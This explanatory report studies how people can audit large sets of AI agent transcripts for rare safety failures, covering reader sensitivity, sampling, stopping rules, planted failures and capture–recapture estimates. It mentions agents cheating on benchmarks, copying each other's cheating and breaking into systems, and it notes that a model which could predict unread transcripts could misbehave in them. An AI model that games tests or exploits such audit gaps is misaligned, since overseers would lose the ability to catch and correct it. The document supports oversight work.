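Disagreement between readers is another clue. In Snapshot Serengeti, 99.8% of the crowd's answers were right when most votes went to one species, but only 85% when the votes were widely spread. Ahuja and colleagues studied six African camera-trap projects and suggest using volunteers' combined answers to identify images that need different treatment. This works only if someone disagrees, and a subtle failure in the running example has a 17% chance of getting five clean reads in a row. Its record then looks exactly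 like a harmless transcript's.

### Why people miss more when targets are rare

In visual searches, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The running example has so far assumed that a reader's sensitivity stays the same however few failures there are.

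Later experiments found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in baggage, and signs of cancer in mammograms and skin images. It also affects professionals, including radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although rarity may not be the only cause.

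The effect is hard to remove. One group of researchers tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one remedy helped people detect more of the rare targets. It gave them short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One theory is that people give up sooner when they rarely find anything. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes this for searches with moving objects, and argues that a rare target has to stand out more before people respond to it. Another theory is that people demand stronger evidence before they report something rare, which is called a criterion shift. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback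 in the low-prevalence effect*, combined earlier studies to examine how feedback contributes to these shifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most misses to mind wandering.

Why readers miss rare things matters for a retirement rule. A second read is a good remedy if one reader's attention wanders, because the next reader will probably still be alert. But if rarity makes all readers demand stronger evidence, they will all be more likely to fail to flag the same borderline transcripts. Asking readers to flag anything that seems slightly suspicious might then help more, though it would also produce more false alarms.

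Suppose rarity lowered sensitivity in the running example from 90% to 70% for conspicuous failures and from 30% to 15% for subtle ones. These figures are invented, though the first drop resembles the one Wolfe and colleagues measured. One read of every transcript would then find about four of the ten failures instead of six, and the share of failures that get five clean reads in a row would rise from 8.4% to 22%.

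This is not a forecast, because reading a long transcript is different from searching a picture and may not produce the same effect. On the other hand, the failures in the running example are 100 times rarer than the rarest targets in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment. An experiment at that prevalence would be hard to run, because a participant would see only one target in 10,000 trials on average.

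Space Warps showed volunteers frequent planted lenses and gave them instant feedback, which is close to the remedy that worked, but they still missed a third of the known lenses.

### What volunteers found that software had missed

The Space Warps volunteers also found 59 new lens candidates, coincidentally the same as the number of known lenses. Three experts graded them, and all three rated 29 as probably or almost certainly lenses. The other 30 were less certain. The search also found 82 already known candidates of similar quality, so about 40% of its best candidates were new.

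*Space Warps II* investigated why the two programs had missed them. RingFinder never examined about 40% of the new candidates because it searched only around certain types of galaxy. Another 50% or so had arcs of the wrong size, shape, colour or position for its settings. The other program, ArcFinder, could detect about 75% of the new candidates with looser settings, but these only doubled the number of lens candidates it found while producing five times as many false positives.

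Volunteers were more flexible than programs. In one image, a small red galaxy cut a blue arc in two. A program would typically detect two pieces, each too short to count, but volunteers recognised a single arc. They also found a red arc, even though the simulated lenses they had practised on were mostly blue. This is a good reason to have people read some transcripts in an audit, since they may recognise a kind of failure that nobody thought to plant or build into a scanner.

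Volunteers and software can also each catch what the other misses. In Supernova Hunters, software first removed most of the false signals, and volunteers then judged what was left. The table shows how well different scores separated real detections from the remaining false signals.

| Score | Real detections missed if 5% of false signals get through | False signals that get through if 5% of real detections are missed |
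|---|---|---|
| Share of volunteers who said "real" | 56% | 75% |
| Software | 70% | 53% |
| SWAP | 41% | 100% |
| Volunteers and software | 36% | 42% |
| SWAP and software | 30% | 30% |

The volunteers' simple vote missed more than half of the real detections when the team kept false signals to 5%. SWAP did better, but no useful threshold would have kept 95% of the real detections, probably because it had given some of them extremely low scores. A safety auditor would care more about the last column, where averaging SWAP's score with the software's gave the best result. The volunteers' votes and the software's scores were only weakly correlated, so each could catch some of what the other missed.

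For one week, the team lowered the minimum software score a candidate needed to be shown to volunteers. One candidate that the software would normally have rejected was a supernova, and every volunteer who saw it said it was real.

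## Is it better to read more transcripts once or fewer transcripts several times?

An auditor looking for rare failures should usually read as many transcripts as possible, once each. Rereading a transcript that already looked clean turns up far fewer failures than reading a new one. Rereading is more useful when few unread transcripts are left, when people disagree about what counts as a failure, or when the auditor needs to know how often readers miss failures.

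### How many transcripts does it take to rule out a failure rate?

Suppose people read a random sample of transcripts once each and find no failures. The collection may still contain some, but the larger the sample, the less likely it is that failures are common. The number of transcripts needed to rule out a given prevalence with 95% confidence is:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − prevalence × sensitivity)

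A read finds a failure only if the transcript contains one and the reader notices it, so the chance that a read finds one is prevalence × sensitivity. The chance that n reads all find nothing is (1 − prevalence × sensitivity)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives the number of reads needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Disease surveys use the same reasoning, and *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* also allows for false positives.

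For rare failures, n, the number of transcripts needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, is roughly 3 ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity), because ln(0.05) is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If readers who never miss a failure find none in 300 transcripts, the auditor can be 95% confident that the prevalence is below 3 in 300, or 1%.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) used this calculation to plan a search for faults in tests of AI agents, such as broken tools or answers that the agent could look up. Ruling out a fault rate of 5% required about 75 transcripts read by people, assuming they notice 80% of faults, or 120 read by an AI scanner, assuming it notices 50%. The formula gives almost the same numbers for these assumptions, but far larger ones for rarer faults.

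| Prevalence to rule out | Sensitivity | Transcripts to read once |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 74 |
| 5% | 50% | 119 |
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate) | 60% | about 620 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60% | about 50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30% (subtle failures only) | about 100,000 |

At the running example's prevalence of ten failures in 100,000 transcripts, the auditor would have to read half the collection, or 50,000 transcripts. The formula assumes that the sample is a tiny part of the collection, and the exact figure is lower, about 41,000. The formula also assumes that an expert checks every flag and throws out the false alarms, and 50,000 reads would produce about 1,000 of them.

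Mohl and colleagues consider it "functionally impossible" to rule out very low rates without an extremely large sample. They think such rates are probably acceptable in a benchmark, where a few faulty tasks hardly change the score. But a safety auditor can't accept a model that breaks into a real company's systems once in 10,000 runs.

The formula also treats each transcript as a separate piece of evidence. Ten attempts at the same task are likely to resemble each other, so they tell the auditor less than ten attempts at different tasks. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes the usual correction for animals that live in herds, which is to multiply the sample size by a "design effect":

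design effect = 1 + (items per group − 1) × correlation within the group

If an auditor reads ten attempts at each task and the correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The auditor then needs 210 transcripts instead of 75, spread over 21 tasks. The correction would matter for agents that copy each other's cheating, as they did in Vaid's experiments.

A sample with no failures shows only that the prevalence is probably below the threshold. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that proving there are none would take a perfect test of every individual. Finding one failure doesn't show that the prevalence is above the threshold either, as *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* points out for disease monitoring. Even when the prevalence is below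 the threshold, an auditor may find one failure in 75 transcripts by chance.

### What 30,000 reads can find

Suppose the team in the running example has time for 30,000 reads and picks its transcripts at random. The table compares four ways to use those reads.

| How the team uses its reads | Transcripts opened | Failures found, on average | Chance of finding at least one | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
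| One read each | 30,000 | 1.8 | 87% | 600 |
| Up to two reads each, escalating at the first flag | about 15,200 | 1.1 | 70% | 600 |
| Stopping when two readers agree | about 14,700 | 0.87 | 61% | 17 |
| Three reads each, escalating any flag | 10,000 | 0.83 | 58% | 590 |

If the team reads each transcript once, it opens three of the ten failures on average and notices 1.8 of them. If it reads each transcript three times, it gets through only a third as many transcripts and opens one failure on average, so it would find fewer failures even if three reads caught every one it opened.

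The agreement rule's advantage is that it produces only 17 false alarms. But reading more transcripts once would still find more failures, even if checking a flag took an expert as long as ten ordinary reads. In the same total time, the team could do 25,000 single reads, check the about 500 false alarms, and find 1.5 failures on average.

Each additional read of the same transcript finds fewer failures than the one before, because the failures that remain are mostly subtle. A second read of a cleared transcript finds about a quarter as many failures as a first read, and a third finds about half as many as a second. If half of the subtle failures were invisible to every reader, as in the earlier example of a shared blind spot, a second read would find only 18% as many as a first.

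Dorner and Hardt (2024) reached a similar conclusion about data labelling in *Don't Label Twice*. They asked how to spend a fixed number of human labels to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate, a problem an auditor has when choosing between two scanners. They proved that, with a large enough budget, it is better to get one label each for as many items as possible than to take a majority vote on fewer items.

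A simplified version of the argument compares three labels on one item with one label on each of three items. Tripling the number of items multiplies the ratio of the difference between the classifiers to random noise by √3, or about 1.73. Taking a majority vote of three labels makes them more reliable, but it multiplies the expected difference by at most 1.5, so labeling more items helps more. The full proof uses a more precise method, and a computer search over nearly five billion combinations of settings found no exception in small samples.

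The theorem assumes that each label is more likely to be right than wrong, which is not true of labels for subtle failures. This doesn't favor repeated reads, though, because a majority vote makes such labels less accurate. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found, in data from human evaluations, that collecting one rating per document gave more stable results than collecting two ratings each for half as many documents.

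### When is a fresh transcript the better bet?

Search theory gives a more general answer, which allows for differences between transcripts. In its standard problem, someone is looking for an object hidden in one of several boxes. Each box takes a certain time to search, and a search may miss the object even when it is there. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, credits the solution to the statistician David Blackwell, whose result appeared in a 1964 paper by Matula, and to Black, who found it independently in 1965. The searcher should always look next in the box with the highest value of:

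probability that the object is there × chance of noticing it ÷ time to search

The probability is updated after every search. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a search of the right box finds it half the time. After one unsuccessful search of the first box, the probability that the object is there falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the searcher should try the second box next.

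The proof treats every possible look as a separate item with its own chance of success and search time. If p is the starting probability that the object is in a box, q the chance of noticing it there and t the time a look takes, the value of the mth look in that box is p(1 − q)ᵐ⁻¹q ÷ t. The expected search time is shortest if the searcher takes the looks in order of value, highest first. This is always possible because each look in a box is worth less than the one before it, so the order never puts a second look before the first.

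The theorem concerns a single hidden object, but the same ordering suits an auditor who wants to find as many failures as possible in a fixed number of reads. Readers retire a transcript when their next read is more likely to find a failure in a new one, whether or not they have reached consensus.

In the running example, it is better to move on to a fresh transcript after one clean read, because a second read would find only a quarter as many failures as a first read of a fresh one. If the reader flags the transcript instead, it moves to the top of the list for an expert or another reader.

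The rule gives more reads to transcripts that are riskier from the start. With the running example's readers, a transcript must start out about four times as likely to contain a failure as the unread ones to be worth a second read after a clean first, just over seven times as likely to be worth a third, and about eleven times as likely to be worth a fourth. The threshold therefore depends on what else there is to read, whereas Snapshot Serengeti applies the same threshold of five "nothing here" answers to every image.

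Reading time also matters, because a transcript that takes 40 minutes has to be four times as likely to yield a failure as one that takes ten to be equally worth reading. This might lead an auditor to put off the longest agent runs indefinitely, even though they give an agent more opportunities to do something dangerous. One solution is to treat each passage of a long transcript as a separate box. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts to cover more transcripts, which makes sense if those passages are the most revealing.

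Lidbetter mainly studies games in which an opponent chooses the hiding place. If every box has the same chance of detection, the opponent should favour boxes that take longer to search, just enough to make all the boxes equally attractive to the searcher. The searcher's best reply involves choosing the order partly at random. This is a reason to keep some random selection in an audit, because a model that could predict which transcripts people would skip could behave badly in those.

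### Using a scanner's score to choose transcripts

If a scanner could flag suspicious transcripts, most auditors would use it to choose at least some of what they read. But if they read only flagged transcripts, the share of failures they find is a poor estimate of the failure rate in the whole collection. Dubois and colleagues recommend oversampling rare but critical cases, such as conversations about a mental health crisis. An auditor who does this has to correct for the oversampling to estimate the overall failure rate.

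The correction, called inverse weighting, requires a known chance of selection for every transcript. If the auditor reads one in ten transcripts of some type, each failure found there counts as ten:

estimated failures = sum of 1 ÷ (chance of selecting the transcript), over all failures found

This is a form of importance sampling, which researchers use to estimate the probability of rare events. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) explains that an event of probability p takes about 1/p ordinary random draws to appear once. Importance sampling draws more often from the cases where the event is likely, then weights the results to keep the estimate right on average.

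Mohl and colleagues used inverse weighting to check their scanners, and it changed one result substantially. People checked 163 of 895 transcripts for instructions that did not make the required answer format clear, deliberately including many that the scanners had flagged. They confirmed the fault in 20 transcripts, 14 of which a scanner based on GPT-5.4 had flagged. The scanner's unweighted sensitivity was therefore 70%, but the weighted estimate was 25%, with a range of 13% to 51%. The six faults the scanner missed came from the large group of unflagged transcripts, of which people had checked only a small share, so the weighting counted each of them many times.

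In the running example, suppose a scanner flags 2,000 transcripts, or 2% of the collection, the same share that Anthropic's first pass selected. The flagged transcripts include all five conspicuous failures and two of the five subtle ones, leaving three subtle failures among the 98,000 unflagged transcripts. These figures are invented, and a real scanner might do much worse. The team now has 10,000 reads and escalates a transcript at the first human flag.

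| How the team uses 10,000 reads | Failures found, on average | Can it estimate the overall rate? |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 transcripts at random, once each | 0.6 | Yes, very roughly |
| All 2,000 flagged transcripts once, and 8,000 of the others at random | 5.2 | Yes, roughly |
| Only the 2,000 flagged transcripts, up to five reads each | 6.7 | No |

The second plan finds almost nine times as many failures as random reading. The team selects each unflagged transcript with a probability of 8,000 ÷ 98,000, so each failure found among them counts as about 12. The weighted total averages six, the number of failures people would find if they read every transcript once. If the team knows that readers have a sensitivity of 60%, it can divide six by 0.6 to get the true number, ten.

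The weighted total is right on average, but it can be far off in a single audit. In about 93% of such audits, readers would find no failures among the unflagged transcripts, and the total would be around five. In the other 7% or so, they would usually find one, and the total would be about 17. The auditor should report this uncertainty along with the estimate.

The third plan finds the most failures because the flagged transcripts are over 100 times as likely as the rest to contain one. By Blackwell's rule, readers should give each flagged transcript 11 clean reads before opening any unflagged ones. But they would then have no chance of finding the three failures that the scanner missed. The rule's results depend on the accuracy of the probabilities the auditor puts into it, and here those all come from the scanner. Eleven reads would also be worth much less than calculated if people tend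 to miss the same things.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between estimating how likely rare events are and exploring what they look like. They note that behaviour too rare to appear in testing will still occur when enough people use a model, and their methods steer a model's output towards such behaviour. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) belong to the same growing field. Researchers who can generate new outputs have an advantage over an auditor with a fixed collection of transcripts, who can change only the order in which they are read and how often. But the auditor's transcripts show what the model actually did.

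### When do repeated reads pay?

Rereading makes sense when the auditor runs out of new transcripts. A team with 2,000 transcripts and time for 10,000 reads can read every transcript once and still have 8,000 reads left for rereading. Rereading can also make sense when new transcripts are expensive to produce. Dorner and Hardt list this as an exception to their theorem, and it could apply to long agent tests. Some of these use between 100 million and 1 billion tokens per task, according to Mohl and colleagues. Running another test may cost more than paying a second person to read part of the first test's transcript.

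Several reads are also useful when people disagree about what counts as a failure and the auditor wants to know how opinion is divided. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated ratings based on real datasets to see how many ratings it takes to distinguish a model from a slightly worse one. One dataset was DICES, which contains 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety.

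The best number of raters per conversation depended on what the researchers measured. Comparing each model's answers with the majority opinion took 1,000 ratings in total, and one rating per conversation worked best. Comparing the full spread of opinion took only 500 ratings, with 80 per conversation. Those 500 ratings cover about six conversations, which was enough to compare models on the spread of opinion in a simulation but is far too few to look for rare failures.

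Other studies have also found that large panels can be useful. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item can make comparisons between models more reproducible without increasing the total number of responses. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each rater's habits across many items, such as being consistently strict. For a set of social media comments rated for toxicity, this raised the best number of raters per comment from 9 to 20.

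Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters are often too few to capture disagreement. For an audit, this supports giving a small sample of borderline transcripts to a large panel before the main reading. If the panel is split, the auditor can clarify the policy and then use one read per transcript.

Repeated reads can also help measure sensitivity, which every calculation here depends on. Mohl and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100 confirmed failures to measure a sensitivity of 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. Finding that many means screening about 1,000 transcripts at a prevalence of 10%, and a million at the running example's prevalence. The team struggled to reach 100 even though its faults were far more common than those in the running example, so most auditors will have to plant failures instead.

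If the auditor wants only the average sensitivity, it is again best to plant many different failures and have each one read once. But single reads can't show whether some failures are harder to notice than others. Suppose readers flag 60 of 100 planted failures. Each failure might have a 60% chance of being noticed, or half might have a 90% chance and the other half 30%. With two independent reads of each, both readers would flag about 36 of the 100 in the first case and 45 in the second. The auditor needs to know which case is closer to the truth, because extra reads add far fewer new detections in the second.

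## How can an auditor estimate what the cleared pile still hides?

To estimate how many failures remain among the transcripts retired as clean, an auditor can have people reread a random sample of those transcripts, plant known failures and count how many are retired as clean, or compare what two independent readers found. All three methods can underestimate the number, because the remaining failures are mostly ones that people find hard to notice.

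Checking the flagged transcripts more carefully doesn't help an auditor estimate what the cleared pile hides. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, proved that studying the items a filter selected puts no limit on what it missed. Two collections can have the same selected items even if the unselected items are all relevant in one collection and all irrelevant in the other. Someone who reads only the selected items can't tell which collection they came from.

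### Rereading a random sample

Lawyers call this an elusion test. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of documents and hand over the relevant ones. The law firm Sidley explains that reviewers then read a random sample of the "null set", the documents that matched no search term or that reviewers judged irrelevant.

In a patent dispute over a neck-worn cooling fan, one company's null set contained 590,706 documents. The company sampled 2,397 of them and found two that were relevant, according to the decision on FindLaw. That rate suggests about 490 missed documents in the full set, but with only two finds, the true number could be from about 60 to 1,800. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that an estimate without such a range can lead people to accept a seriously incomplete search.

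An audit team would draw transcripts at random from the cleared pile and mix them with unread ones, so that readers don't know which have already been cleared. An expert would check any flags. If people reread 3,000 cleared transcripts and find no failures, then by the rule of three, the share they would flag as failures is below 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If they notice 80% of failures, the upper limit on the true share is 0.1% ÷ 0.8 = 0.125%, or at most 125 failures in a pile of 100,000.

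That is not very reassuring if the whole collection has only ten failures. If a pile of 100,000 transcripts contains four failures, this test would miss all four about 91% of the time. People would have to reread about 66,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Even the 80% is optimistic, because in the running example the next reader notices only about 38% of the failures left after one clean read. At that rate, rereading the entire pile would have about an 85% chance of finding at least one of the four. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's correction for imperfect readers conservatively uses the lowest sensitivity for any kind of item. Here that is the 30% for subtle failures, which raises the limit from 125 to about 330.

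Choosing transcripts more cleverly can't avoid most of these reads. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also proved that ruling out m missed items in a pile of N takes on the order of N ÷ m reads, even if the auditor chooses each item based on earlier results. The proof uses a pile that is clean except for m failures placed at random. An auditor who reads only a few items will probably miss all the failures and so get the same results as from a clean pile.

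If readers make no mistakes, an auditor would have to read about 52,000 randomly chosen transcripts from the running example's 98,000 cleared ones to rule out four or more failures with 95% confidence. Any method that reliably passes a clean pile must average at least about 23,000 reads. An auditor who suspects certain transcripts can sample those more heavily, but still has to sample the rest.

An audit can also miss a large share of the failures even when the failure rate in the cleared pile is low. If four of ten failures remain among 98,000 cleared transcripts, the pile's failure rate is only 0.004%, but the audit has missed 40% of the failures. Document reviewers measure this with recall, the share of all relevant items that the search found. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from an association of specialists in legal document review, explains that elusion tests have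 become popular partly because recall is hard to measure when relevant documents are rare.

*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) similarly argues that two common sample sizes, 385 and 2,400, give only a coarse estimate of recall, which may expose a major failure but can't guarantee success. If 1% of documents are relevant, a sample of 2,400 contains only about 24 relevant ones, and the estimate of recall depends entirely on those.

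An elusion sample alone can also overestimate recall, according to ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, which recommends sampling the documents people have already reviewed as well. In an audit, these would include flagged transcripts that the expert dismissed as false alarms.

### Planting failures

Planting failures is much cheaper than rereading most of the pile. The share of planted failures that readers catch gives an estimate of the total number of real ones:

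estimated failures = real failures found ÷ share of planted failures found

With one read per transcript, readers in the running example find six of the ten real failures on average. The auditor's conclusion from this depends on what the auditor planted.

| Planted failures | Share found | Estimated total | Estimated number still in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conspicuous | 90% | 6.7 | 0.7 |
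| Half conspicuous, half subtle | 60% | 10 | 4 |
| All subtle | 30% | 20 | 14 |

Only the even mix gives the right answer, but an auditor can't be sure which mix is right without knowing what is in the pile. The error can be large, and in Space Warps, volunteers found 94% of the simulated lenses but only 66% of the known real ones.

Planted failures are also useful when an audit finds nothing. If readers catch 60% of planted failures and have read every transcript once, the chance that they would miss all of four real failures is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. The auditor can therefore rule out four or more real failures with 95% confidence. If all the real failures were subtle, and so harder to catch, the auditor could rule out only nine or more.

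Failures that people have already caught are the easiest to copy and plant, but they would include too many that are easy to spot. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that the items a filter has caught are not a representative sample of all relevant items. A failure found in an elusion test is better to copy, because at least one reader has already missed it.

An auditor can also alter known failures by a method chosen in advance, such as paraphrasing, and test whether readers catch them. If readers caught all 300 altered versions, one for each of 300 representative failures, the auditor could be 97.5% confident that readers would miss no more than about 1.2% of such versions. The result would not apply to failures that differ in other ways.

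Mohl and colleagues created artificial faults by changing benchmark tasks and prompts, leaving the rest of the benchmark unchanged. They used these faults to develop their scanners but left them out of the performance figures. An auditor could similarly set up a task that leads a model to misbehave, rather than paste a suspicious command into a finished transcript. Pasted text may not fit the surrounding text, and readers could learn to look for the mismatch instead of the failure. To check for this, the auditor could show experts a mix of real and planted failures and ask which are planted.

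How often to show planted failures depends on whether the auditor wants to measure readers' average sensitivity or each reader's own. If planted failures make up 1% of 100,000 reads, the auditor gets 1,000 results, enough to measure average sensitivity to within about 3 percentage points. But if 100 people share the work, each sees only ten planted failures, which measures that person's sensitivity to within about 30 points. At one in ten, the lowest rate in Space Warps, each reader would see 100 and the margin would shrink to about 10 points, but planted failures would take up a tenth of the reading.

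Frequent planted failures may also keep readers alert, so the measured sensitivity applies only while they continue.

### Comparing two readers

Capture–recapture comes from ecology. Researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the researchers probably marked about half of the population the first time. In an audit, two people read the same transcripts separately, and the failures they both find correspond to the marked animals:

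estimated failures = found by reader A × found by reader B ÷ found by both

In the running example, each reader finds six failures on average, including 4.5 that the other also finds. The estimated total is 6 × 6 ÷ 4.5 = 8, but the true total is ten. Together the readers find 7.5 different failures, so the estimated number remaining is 0.5, while the true number is 2.5.

The formula assumes that B is as likely to find a failure that A missed as one that A found. But B finds 75% of the failures A found and only 38% of those A missed, because both tend to miss the subtle ones. If half of the subtle failures were invisible to everyone, the estimate would fall to 7.3. Chatterjee and Bhuyan (2017), in *On the estimation of population size*, note that the two captures are often not independent and propose a model that allows for this.

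If the auditor could sort failures by difficulty, separate estimates for conspicuous and subtle ones would remove this bias, because five of each would add up to the correct total of ten. But there are so few subtle failures that the two readers would have none in common in about 62% of audits, and the formula would divide by zero. The Chapman version avoids this by adding one to each count:

estimated failures = (found by A + 1) × (found by B + 1) ÷ (found by both + 1) − 1

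This always gives an answer, but with such small numbers it is still a rough one.

False alarms have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of a computer-checked mathematical proof, shows that if one list is complete and correct but half of the items on the other are false, the estimate is twice the true number. In the running example, applying the original formula to the two readers' unchecked flags would give about 90,000 failures, so an expert has to remove the false alarms first.

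Software engineers use capture–recapture to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. In an early study, Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 review sessions, but they could not check the estimates because the true number of defects was unknown.

The method also conflicts with a rule that escalates a transcript at the first flag. The second reader would never see the failures that the first one found, so no failure would be found by both. Both people have to read every transcript whatever the other decides, which doubles the reading.

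### Stopping rules from document review

Lawyers and medical researchers also have to decide when they can stop reading. In technology-assisted review, software ranks documents by how relevant they seem, people read from the top, and the software updates the ranking as they go. Researchers use the same approach to screen studies for systematic reviews, which try to gather all the evidence on a question. They usually aim for a set recall, such as finding 95% of the relevant studies.

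Some stopping rules are only rules of thumb. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) describes rules that end a review after 50 or 200 irrelevant documents in a row, or once half the collection has been read.

Under the Target rule, reviewers first read documents at random until they have found ten relevant ones. They then start a ranked search without telling the software about those ten, and stop once the search has found all ten. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) calculate in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that this gives 95% confidence of finding at least 74% of the relevant documents. Raising that share to 80% at the same confidence would require at least 14 relevant documents in the random sample.

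These hidden documents serve the same purpose as planted failures, but they are a random sample of real failures. In the running example, however, readers choosing documents at random would have to read the whole collection to find ten failures, even if they never missed one.

Another rule, CMH (named after its inventors, Callaghan and Müller-Hansen), calculates how likely the results so far would be if the search had missed its target, and stops the search when that probability is low enough. *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026) tested it and 14 other rules in simulations based on 81 sets of fully screened records. The table shows some of the results for a target recall of 80%. Extra reading is the average share of the remaining records that people read after reaching the target.

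| Rule | Runs that missed the target | Average recall | Extra reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMH | 0% | 98% | 23% |
| Hidden relevant records | 1% | 97% | 42% |
| Ranking scores with a margin for error | 3% | 96% | 25% |
| Estimate from an initial random sample | 45% | 79% | 8% |

CMH was the only method that never stopped too early at any target. At a 95% target, its extra reading rose to 34%. Stopping after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row did far worse, with an average recall of 34%. The figures for hidden records leave out the work of finding them, which would take about 300 random reads on average. One of the study's authors helped invent CMH. The study didn't test Bron and colleagues' own rule, which is related to capture–recapture and did well in their simulations.

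Repke and colleagues excluded collections in which fewer than about 1% of records were relevant, which is 100 times the rate in the running example. CMH's guarantee still holds when relevant items are rarer, but the saving almost disappears. If an audit has found six failures, missing a seventh would lower recall to six out of seven, or 86%, so the auditor has to rule out even one missed failure to be confident of 95% recall.

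The next table uses CMH's formula to show how much of the remaining pile auditors would have to read to be 95% confident of 95% recall. It assumes that they pick transcripts at random, judge every one correctly, and find no more failures.

| Failures already found | Missed failures to rule out | Share of remaining transcripts to read |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 or more | 95% |
| 60 | 4 or more | 53% |
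| 600 | 32 or more | 9% |

If an audit has found six failures, readers who notice 80% of failures could not reach 95% confidence even by rereading everything once. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, which introduced CMH, similarly finds the method best suited to large collections with many relevant documents.

*Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* looked at 96 published reviews that let software exclude records without human review, and 57 of them did not state their stopping rule.

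### Why early stopping distorts failure rates

Deciding when to stop reading based on the results biases the estimated failure rate. Suppose 1% of transcripts are failures and a team of perfect readers stops at the first one it finds. The team would estimate a rate of 5% if that is the 20th transcript and 0.5% if it is the 200th. Over many audits, the average estimate would be 4.7%, because early finds produce high estimates. The team can correct this by reading until it has found a fixed number of failures, r, of at least two. If that takes n transcripts, an unbiased estimate is (r − 1) ÷ (n − 1).

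Stopping a review as soon as its estimated recall reaches the target makes an audit look more thorough than it is. Lewis and colleagues illustrate this with a large collection in which every document is relevant and the goal is to find half of them. The reviewers choose a random test sample and stop when they have found half of it. With a sample of ten, they would stop at the fifth and report a recall of 50%, but true recall would average about 45%, because they would sometimes reach the fifth early by chance.

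Repeating an elusion test until it finds nothing causes the same problem. A pile of 100,000 transcripts with 125 failures has only a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-transcript test once, but about a one in four chance of passing at least one of five such tests. If the team plans for five tests, it can allow a 1% chance of error in each instead of 5%. The upper limit after a test that finds nothing would then be about 192 failures instead of 125. The team also needs a fresh sample each time because, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari explain, results that helped improve a filter can't also be used to certify it.

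Lewis and colleagues correct for early stopping by requiring reviewers to find more of the test sample. To be 95% confident of 80% recall with a sample of 50 relevant documents, reviewers have to find 45 of them, not 40.

A retirement rule can also distort estimates of readers' sensitivity. Suppose each transcript goes to an expert at the first flag or retires after five clean reads, and the auditor plants equal numbers of conspicuous and subtle failures. If the true average sensitivity is 60%, two natural ways to calculate it give the wrong answer.

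| Calculation | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Share of readers who flagged each failure, averaged over all failures | 72% |
| All flags ÷ all reads | 47% |
| First reads only | 60% |

The first figure is too high because a flag ends the reading. If the first reader flags a failure, it counts as 100%, and nobody else has a chance to miss it. The second is too low because subtle failures get more reads than conspicuous ones and so have more influence on the total. Counting only first reads avoids both problems, since every transcript gets exactly one. To also measure how later readers perform, the auditor can exempt a random sample of transcripts from the rule and have each one read the same number of times.

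## What would a retirement rule for safety audits look like?

An audit finds more failures, with fewer reads, if it sends a transcript to an expert as soon as one reader flags it instead of waiting for a majority vote. But experts then have far more false alarms to check. The table compares the two rules on the running example, in which 10 of 100,000 transcripts are failures. Its figures hold if readers judge independently and experts decide every escalated case correctly.

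| Protocol | Reads | Escalations | Failures caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reads, escalating if at least two readers flag | 300,000 | about 120 | 5.9 |
| The same, stopping once two readers agree | about 204,000 | about 120 | 5.9 |
| One read, escalating any flag | 100,000 | about 2,000 | 6.0 |
| Up to two reads, escalating at the first flag | about 198,000 | about 4,000 | 7.5 |
| Screened: up to three reads for the 10,000 riskiest and one for 20,000 others, escalating at the first flag | about 49,000 | about 1,000 | 6.9 |

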